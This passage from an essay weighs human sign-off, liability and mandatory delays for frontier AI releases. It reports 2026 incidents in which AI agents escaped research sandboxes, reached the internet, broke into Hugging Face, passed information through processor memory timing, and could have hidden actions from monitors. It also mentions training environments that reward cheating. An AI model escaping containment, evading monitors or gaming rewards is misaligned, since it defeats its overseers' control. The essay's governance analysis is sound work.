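Suppose the delay and bad feeling caused by an independent review would reduce her payoff by 0.1. The reviewers object to 60 per cent of the dangerous models that reach her and 5 per cent of the safe ones. If they raise no objection, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 2 per cent to 0.85 per cent. At a penalty of 100, she won't accept a risk above 1 per cent, so without a review she refuses to sign off and gains nothing. If she commissions the review and follows its advice, her average net gain is 0.04.

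| Penalty | Expected gain if she signs without a review | Expected gain if she follows a review | Her best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 | Sign without a review |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.52 | Commission the review |
| 100 | −1.00 | 0.04 | Commission the review |
| 150 | −2.00 | −0.36 | Refuse everything |

A penalty between about 14 and 104 leads her to get the review. With no penalty she wouldn't bother, and with a very large one she would refuse every model whatever the reviewers said. With *L* at 100 and *C* at 10, following the review is worth 0.71 per model to the public, before counting what the company pays the reviewers. Her signature then adds safety even though she understood none of the evidence, because signing gave her a reason to find people who did.

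Narrowing the release could help in a similar way. Suppose that limiting a model to a thousand vetted customers cuts the chance of harm from 2 to 0.5 per cent and reduces her gain from 1 to 0.7. With a penalty of 100, she would refuse a general release and approve the limited one, which gains her 0.2 on average. She would need a reason to believe the lower figure, but "fewer people can misuse it" is easier to assess than 300 pages of experiments. Having fewer users would be a poor reason, though, if the danger was that the model might escape control inside the company.

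This is a good reply to the claim that liability can't improve an uninformed signer's decisions, but it holds only if she has the time, money and authority to ask for more, and if somebody else can judge what she can't. If the reviewers make the same mistakes as the research agents, she loses 0.1 without learning anything.

Liability can also encourage worse habits. A signer who can be punished only for what she knew has a reason not to ask questions. If she must instead show that she took care, she may hire the most agreeable reviewer or commission lengthy documentation that protects only her. Holding her responsible for what she should have found out addresses the first problem. To address the second, someone else could choose the reviewers, or the company could publish how many deliberately planted errors the reviewers catch.

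### Doctors, lawyers and chief executives

American health insurers have promised that people will make decisions for which algorithms now supply some of the evidence. In a lawsuit filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and their families accuse UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care after hospital stays. The patients belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the public insurance scheme for older Americans. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* explains that the algorithm compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how many days of care the patient should need. In a 2023 statement quoted by the Wisconsin Law Journal (2025), UnitedHealthcare said it used the tool as a guide to the care a patient may need, not to make coverage determinations.

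In February 2025, a federal judge threw out most of the claims because federal law overrode them, but allowed two claims about the patients' contracts to continue, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that these two claims depend on documents in which the insurer told members that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. The case therefore raises the question of how much judgement a promised human decision must involve. It was still unresolved in August 2026, when the patients' lawyers filed their *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), and the accusations remain unproven.

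HEALTH CARE un-covered alleges that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the algorithm's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If that is right, the employer penalised staff for disagreeing with the algorithm. A professional who signs under such a target has a personal reason to approve whatever the algorithm recommends. If she were also liable for bad denials, she could be punished for following the algorithm as well as for departing from it. A release board would face the same conflict if its members lost their bonuses whenever they delayed a model.

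The complaint over nH Predict alleges that patients won about 90 per cent of appeals but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Press reports often treat the 90 per cent as the tool's error rate, but patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so these figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. They do suggest that a right to challenge a decision holds few people to account if hardly anybody uses it.

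Lawyers have a clearer duty. In American federal courts, a lawyer has to sign each filing, and by presenting it she vouches that she has made a reasonable inquiry into its contents. In 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan and Cromwell submitted a court filing with invented citations. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in minutes whether a case exists, so a lawyer who signs such a filing could have found the errors and removed them, and it is fair to blame her. The incident also shows that personal responsibility and a firm's reputation don't guarantee that even an easy check gets done, though one failure can't show how many false citations the rule prevents.

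A member who is asked to sign a release report can check that the studies it cites exist, and she has no good excuse for signing without doing so. Her duty of reasonable inquiry is much less clear for the overall estimate of risk, because there may be no inquiry she could make that would reveal an error.

The closest large-scale test of personal signatures is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of each American listed company to certify its financial reports personally. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. Few chief executives can audit a multinational company's accounts themselves, so they depend on other people's work much as a release board does.

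*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act. But they increasingly changed how they ran the business to improve the figures, for example by cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Such changes can damage a company without making its accounts false. Developers might respond similarly to a signature that covers only listed tests, by reducing the risks those tests measure in ways that increase other risks.

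The study can't isolate the effect of the signature. The same act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and the scandals had already made investors and auditors more suspicious. A narrower study, *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007), found no significant reaction in share prices when executives of large companies swore to their past accounts in the summer of 2002, as the US securities regulator had ordered. Investors apparently learned little from the signatures, although an oath about past accounts couldn't have improved those accounts. Better reporting after 2002 is therefore weak evidence for signatures alone, and somewhat stronger evidence for signatures combined with audits, internal controls and a regulator.

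### Whether the company can answer instead

Bovens calls the difficulty of finding the responsible person in a large organisation the problem of many hands. Decisions cross many desks, and the people who shaped them may have left before anything goes wrong. He describes four ways for a forum to deal with this, and each would treat the hypothetical release differently:

| Who answers | What would happen after a disaster | Main difficulty |
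|---|---|---|
| The organisation | The company explains the decision and pays | The people involved may lose nothing |
| The person at the top | The chief executive takes the blame outside and questions her staff inside | She may have had little to do with the error |
| Any member of the group | Each board member answers for the whole decision | Members who objected answer for those who didn't |
| Each person for her own part | Investigators work out what each researcher, manager and board member did | The evidence may not show who contributed what |

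Bovens thinks the most morally satisfactory approach is to hold each person responsible for her own contribution. Making any member answer for the whole group, in his view, suits only special cases, such as small bodies that decide together. A five-member board may be such a case, provided its record shows who objected. Sanchez's position was closer to that of the person at the top. "I am ultimately responsible and stand accountable," he told the court, according to Stars and Stripes.

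The company usually meets the conditions for blame better than the approver does. It trained the research agents, chose how many people would check them and decided how much time the board would get. It can also pay more than any employee. If the law made it pay for the harm its models caused, it would have a reason to improve the training, the checking and the time allowed for review, whether or not anybody signed. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases. Workers had developed a deadly cancer after exposure at several employers, and nobody could prove which employer had caused it, so the courts made each one pay in proportion to the exposure. A court could similarly divide the cost of an AI disaster between a developer and the firms that built or tested parts of the system, without having to identify a single culprit.

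Corporate liability is limited too, by what the company can pay. If a company is worth 50, liability for a loss of 1,000 may deter it no more than liability for a loss of 50. Its managers may also have left with their bonuses before the harm appears. Personal responsibility helps because a manager can't pass a prison sentence or a professional ban on to shareholders. It does more good when it falls on people who could have acted differently, such as a manager who removed a caveat or refused to pay for a review, than when it falls automatically on whoever signed last.

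A company can also explain itself to a forum without presenting the person who signed off. OpenAI appeared before an Australian inquiry in October 2026. Such an inquiry can ask a company why it released a model, what it knew and what it has changed since, without first knowing which employee signed. It can also hear from people in a country whose voters have no say over an American developer.

Appearing before an inquiry is only part of accountability as Bovens defines it. The company must also have some obligation, even an informal one, to explain itself, and must face possible consequences if its answers are bad. The inquiry needn't impose those consequences itself. Bovens points out that ombudsmen and audit offices often can't enforce their recommendations and leave that to parliaments, which can put pressure on ministers. An Australian inquiry would similarly depend on a parliament or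 regulator willing to restrict a model's sale or use in Australia. To decide whether to do so, the parliament or regulator would need the company's test records and the reasons it gave at the time. A signature alone would only show them whom to question.

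## Sign-off as delay and as a power to refuse

A board can keep its choice open by delaying sign-off, whereas an inquiry held after a disaster can't undo the release. A member can ask for a delay even if she doesn't understand the 300-page report or can't tell a good experiment from a bad one, and under some conditions she will be right.

### The value of waiting

Economists worked out those conditions in the 1970s for decisions about land. Suppose a government can flood a valley to generate electricity. If it floods the valley this year and botanists discover next year that a valuable plant grew only there, the plant is gone for good. Waiting a year would lose a year's electricity, but the government could still build the dam. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*,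 showed that the chance to learn something gives waiting a value that an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

Delaying an irreversible commitment can have option value, or "quasi-option value" in environmental economics, which the OECD defines as the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by the delay. The argument holds even if she cares only about the average result and doesn't understand the evidence she already has. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Hanemann (1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information about the consequences of a development would arrive with time, whether or not it went ahead.

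### A four-week wait

As before, let *p*, the chance that a model presented as safe is dangerous, be 2 per cent, and let *L*, the loss from releasing a dangerous one, be 100. Suppose the company waits four weeks after receiving the report. In that time it discovers the danger in 30 per cent of dangerous models, which it then withholds. Each week of delay costs 0.1 if the model is safe, because people go without its benefits. On average, the wait gains

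0.02 × 0.30 × 100 = 0.60

and costs

0.98 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.39

If a safe model's total benefit is 10, releasing immediately would gain 7.80 on average, and waiting first would gain 8.01, which is 0.21 more per model. The board can therefore be right to delay a model that it ought to approve if forced to decide today.

The wait has to reveal at least 19.6 per cent of dangerous models for its benefits to match the losses from delay. If nobody learns anything during the wait, its only benefit is that any harm starts four weeks later, which offsets very little of those losses. If news during the wait also led the company to withhold 2 per cent of safe models, nearly all of the net gain would disappear.

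Longer waits tend to bring diminishing returns. The table assumes that each four-week wait reveals 30 per cent of the dangers still hidden when it begins.

| Length of wait | Dangerous models revealed | Gain | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 30% | 0.60 | 0.39 | +0.21 |
| 8 weeks | 51% | 1.02 | 0.78 | +0.24 |
| 12 weeks | 66% | 1.31 | 1.18 | +0.14 |
| 4 weeks, with nobody looking | 0% | 0 | 0.39 | −0.39 |

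Given these figures, the board should wait eight weeks and no longer. Its members can reach that conclusion without following the experiments, but somebody has to supply the 30 per cent estimate. The company's own history would help. A member could ask how many serious faults staff found in earlier models in the month after the safety report, and she would understand the answer.

### When a wait teaches nothing

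A delay helps only if someone uses it to look for problems in the right place. In early July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests caused an outage in one of its internal systems. The company closed a known security hole, removed exposed passwords and keys, rebuilt the system and resumed the tests. Within about a week, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had used the interruption to repair the damage, but it resumed the tests without understanding the agents well enough to prevent the attack.

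Some information comes only from using a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. They saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures. In one incident, according to IT Brief UK, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Hanemann's condition fails in such cases because the information doesn't arrive by itself. If a model sits unused for four weeks, people may learn of far fewer than 30 per cent of its dangers. They would learn of more through limited use under close monitoring, at some risk.

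Delaying a model's release doesn't remove the risk if staff or research agents are already using it in risky ways. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the main driver of the intrusion was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A board that controlled only public releases could have delayed release for a year without preventing the attack. Sign-off can help against this kind of danger only if it comes before internal use, or before training in which a model can run code and reach other computers.

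The act also has to be hard to reverse. A company that offers a model over the internet can switch it off, so if early problems are likely to be small, it may learn more by releasing the model to a few users and withdrawing it if necessary. It can't withdraw the model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make the model work, because anyone may have kept a copy. Withdrawing a model also doesn't remove a pathogen that somebody has already made with its help.

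### A compulsory waiting period

None of this obviously requires a person. A law could forbid any release until four weeks after the safety report, and cancel the release if the model failed any of a list of tests in the meantime. If the list covered everything the wait revealed, the rule would gain the same 0.21 per model without a board. It would also be less vulnerable to pressure than five people whose colleagues want to launch.

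A board can respond to news that nobody put on the list. The news from OpenAI that led Anthropic to search its old records, for example, wouldn't have appeared on a list of Anthropic's own test results. Such news can also be much easier to understand than a safety report. A member who can't follow the report can still see why it matters that a similar model has broken into another company. Suppose a third of the dangers that come to light do so in a form the rule doesn't cover. The rule then stops 20 per cent of dangerous models, and its gain falls to 0.40, which barely covers the loss from waiting. A board that recognised the dangers the rule missed would add 0.20 per model.

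People can also extend a wait when they are still learning from it, but the same discretion lets them do worse than a rule would. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) that reward cheating, and people decide whether each flag is correct. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, which left flawed environments in training too long. A rule that held back every flagged environment until someone repaired it would have been safer in those cases, though it would also have held back some sound ones.

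A company could combine the two by setting a minimum wait that the board may lengthen but not shorten. The default also matters, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a useful one for the company's research. When monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The teams therefore need to understand what the model is doing only if they want to let it continue.

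Singapore's government recommends a similar default for companies that use AI agents. The digital ministry's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026) announced the guidance in January. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), calls for human approval before high-stakes actions and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments. If the approver can't be reached, the system should refuse the action. The framework acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do, so it focuses their attention on the steps where a mistake is hardest to undo.

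One of its case studies is CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without asking, but it needs approval to change them or run commands. A suspicious command needs fresh approval even if the user has already approved that type of command. The framework doesn't measure whether such approvals prevent harm. Its principle would still apply to a frontier developer, which could require sign-off before connecting a new model to the internet or publishing its weights, but not for routine experiments.

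### The pauses of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their most advanced work. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

| Work that stopped | Trigger | Length | What the company found or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that a coming model, Astra, had critical cyberattack abilities | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
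| OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind | The same | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements before the restart |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems | Brief for in-house tests; outside tests had resumed by August 31 | Too much reliance on a single layer of defence |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | The same | Several weeks for most; some were still paused on August 31 | An automatic filter that blocks attempts to escape |
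| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, from September 20 to October 1 | Unknown software flaws; an end to live internet access in frontier training |

Neither OpenAI's post of August 18 nor Anthropic's of August 31 names the person or committee that ordered the pauses, so the pauses can't be credited to the companies' formal approvers. Each pause came after something had already gone wrong or a model had shown dangerous abilities. The pauses are better evidence on whether a company learns anything useful by stopping than on whether its formal approvers will refuse.

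OpenAI used an 11-day pause in training in September to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and faults in OpenAI's own services, which allowed them to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes agents in supposedly isolated environments passing information to each other through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory. OpenAI discovered these problems by searching for them, with AI systems doing much of the search, and the delay alone would not have revealed them.

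Anthropic had tried a planned pause in the spring. Its training environments were multiplying faster than its systems could vet them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month while staff tested and repaired the existing ones. Staff found problems in more than 10 per cent. This pause is closer to the hypothetical board's four-week wait than the emergency pauses are. The pause missed some flaws, and Anthropic suspects that these contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. In its later assessment of those incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment so severe.

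Outsiders have only partly checked what the pauses achieved. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs when they announced their findings on October 22. By then OpenAI had been training frontier models again for three weeks and had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic later postponed its next model to January, as Mathur reported.

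### Keeping the decision in human hands

A separate argument for human sign-off doesn't depend on how many dangers a delay reveals. If each AI system decided whether the company should build its successor, no person would have to agree to any step. Requiring a human approver prevents this even if she never refuses, because the process stops unless she acts. Her approval may not make any particular model safer, but requiring it leaves people able to reject a later model for reasons they don't have yet.

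This is another case of option value, because authority may be hard to get back. A company that stopped making these decisions would lose the staff and habits needed to make them, and an AI system that held the power might not give it up. People are still learning how far they can trust such systems. Suppose the present systems are dangerously misaligned, and people have a 30 per cent chance of finding out before each new model. Over three models, they have a 66 per cent chance of finding out while they can still refuse the next one. They might find out just as soon without a required sign-off, but they would then have to interrupt a process that was already running.

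Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers how much people could hand over to AI systems without losing control of the long-term future. It proposes that AI systems do almost all the work of managing AI risk, including building safer successors and making strategic decisions. Humans would keep the decisions that depend most on values, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run. The systems would remain corrigible, meaning they would accept correction from a chosen group of people or a human-run institution. Redwood Research would hand the work to systems only slightly more capable than it requires, because it expects more capable ones to be harder to align.

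The hope is that AI systems that start out good enough will make their successors wiser and better aligned. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like this can happen but unsure how hard it would be to achieve, and it warns that a rushed handover would carry huge risks. It mostly sets aside the possibility that the first systems are scheming, which it treats as a separate problem.

Under the proposal, AI systems would help determine whether to build more capable successors. People would keep the ability to correct the systems but wouldn't sign off on every successor. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is closer to a switch than a gate. Redwood Research says that, ideally, something like a safety case would come before each further advance, but it thinks this is unlikely and expects human work to become too slow to compete. One advantage of a gate is that people who control the computers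 and passwords can withhold approval whether or not an AI system cooperates. If they can correct the system only with its cooperation, they are relying on a property they may have misjudged.

But an approver who always agrees may have authority in name only. If a misaligned system writes the safety report and she signs whatever it recommends, its recommendation determines its own successor, and her authority protects no one until somebody discovers the problem. The argument from retained authority therefore depends on whether she could refuse if she had a reason to.

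### Whether an unused power still works

Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop as only a claim until it has been tested. An approver's record may not show whether she would use that power, because even good approvers rarely refuse. If 2 per cent of the models submitted for approval are dangerous, an approver who refuses exactly those has a 67 per cent chance of approving 20 in a row. An approver who signs everything is certain to do the same, so 20 straight approvals do little to distinguish the two.

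IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change what an agent proposes, since a low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and suggests tracking how quickly they respond. These measures are useful for someone who reviews hundreds of actions a week, but a release board might make three or four decisions a year, so it would need a different test. The company could give the board a report with a serious planted flaw, without warning the launch team, and see what happens after a refusal. The test would show whether the engineers obey or somebody finds a way round the refusal, whether they can technically launch the model without the board's approval, and whether the member who led the refusal keeps her bonus.

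The 2026 pauses tested part of this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, on July 20 OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features. Both companies could evidently stop a lot of valuable work when they wanted to. OpenAI reported great cost and delays, and experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for its investigation of the attack alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

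But those were emergencies, and the reason for stopping was plain. It would be harder for one member to refuse a model because of her doubts when it had a favourable report and a launch date, and the pauses don't show that either company would let her.

### Competitors and urgent repairs

Competition increases a company's losses from delaying a release. In the example, a four-week wait is no longer worthwhile if the loss per week exceeds about 0.15. A developer whose customers are leaving for a rival may lose far more than that, but the rival gains much of what the developer loses, and the customers still get a model. The company might lose 0.5 from a week's delay while everyone together, including the company, loses only 0.1. Executives who count only their own company's losses will then release too soon, even if they have estimated the danger correctly.

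A waiting period that applied to every developer would remove much of this pressure. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants AI companies to slow down voluntarily and also wants mandatory safety rules. Anthropic distinguishes between slowing down inside one company, which that company can do alone, and slowing the whole field, which it says requires verifiable coordination between government and industry. Redwood Research argues that a careful developer acting alone may need to stay ahead of careless ones to defend against what they build, so continuing past the point where it can be confident in its own systems could sometimes lower the overall risk. That may be true in some situations, but every company in a race has a reason to believe its own situation is one of them.

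Delay can also be dangerous when a repair is waiting for approval. Suppose a model already in use has a fault that causes an expected loss of 0.5 a week, and a new version would fix it. Waiting four weeks then adds an expected loss of 2.0, more than three times the 0.60 that the wait gains. Something similar happened with Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Its developers corrected an error in the source code in February 2026 but didn't release a new version at the time. OpenAI later discovered that attackers could use the error to run their own code on other people's systems. Nobody had known in February that it was a security risk, so no approver was holding up an urgent fix, but users went on running the faulty version for months after the developers had corrected the code.

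Requiring sign-off only for actions that add risk would avoid much of this problem. Anthropic's new filter blocks a suspected escape before the model's action takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person, and no approver could act that quickly. A repaired model is a harder case because the new version may have its own faults. The company could withdraw the old version immediately, without sign-off, and give the board its four weeks to consider the replacement. But if hospitals were using the old version to defend their networks, switching it off would be dangerous too, and somebody would have to decide within hours which risk to take.
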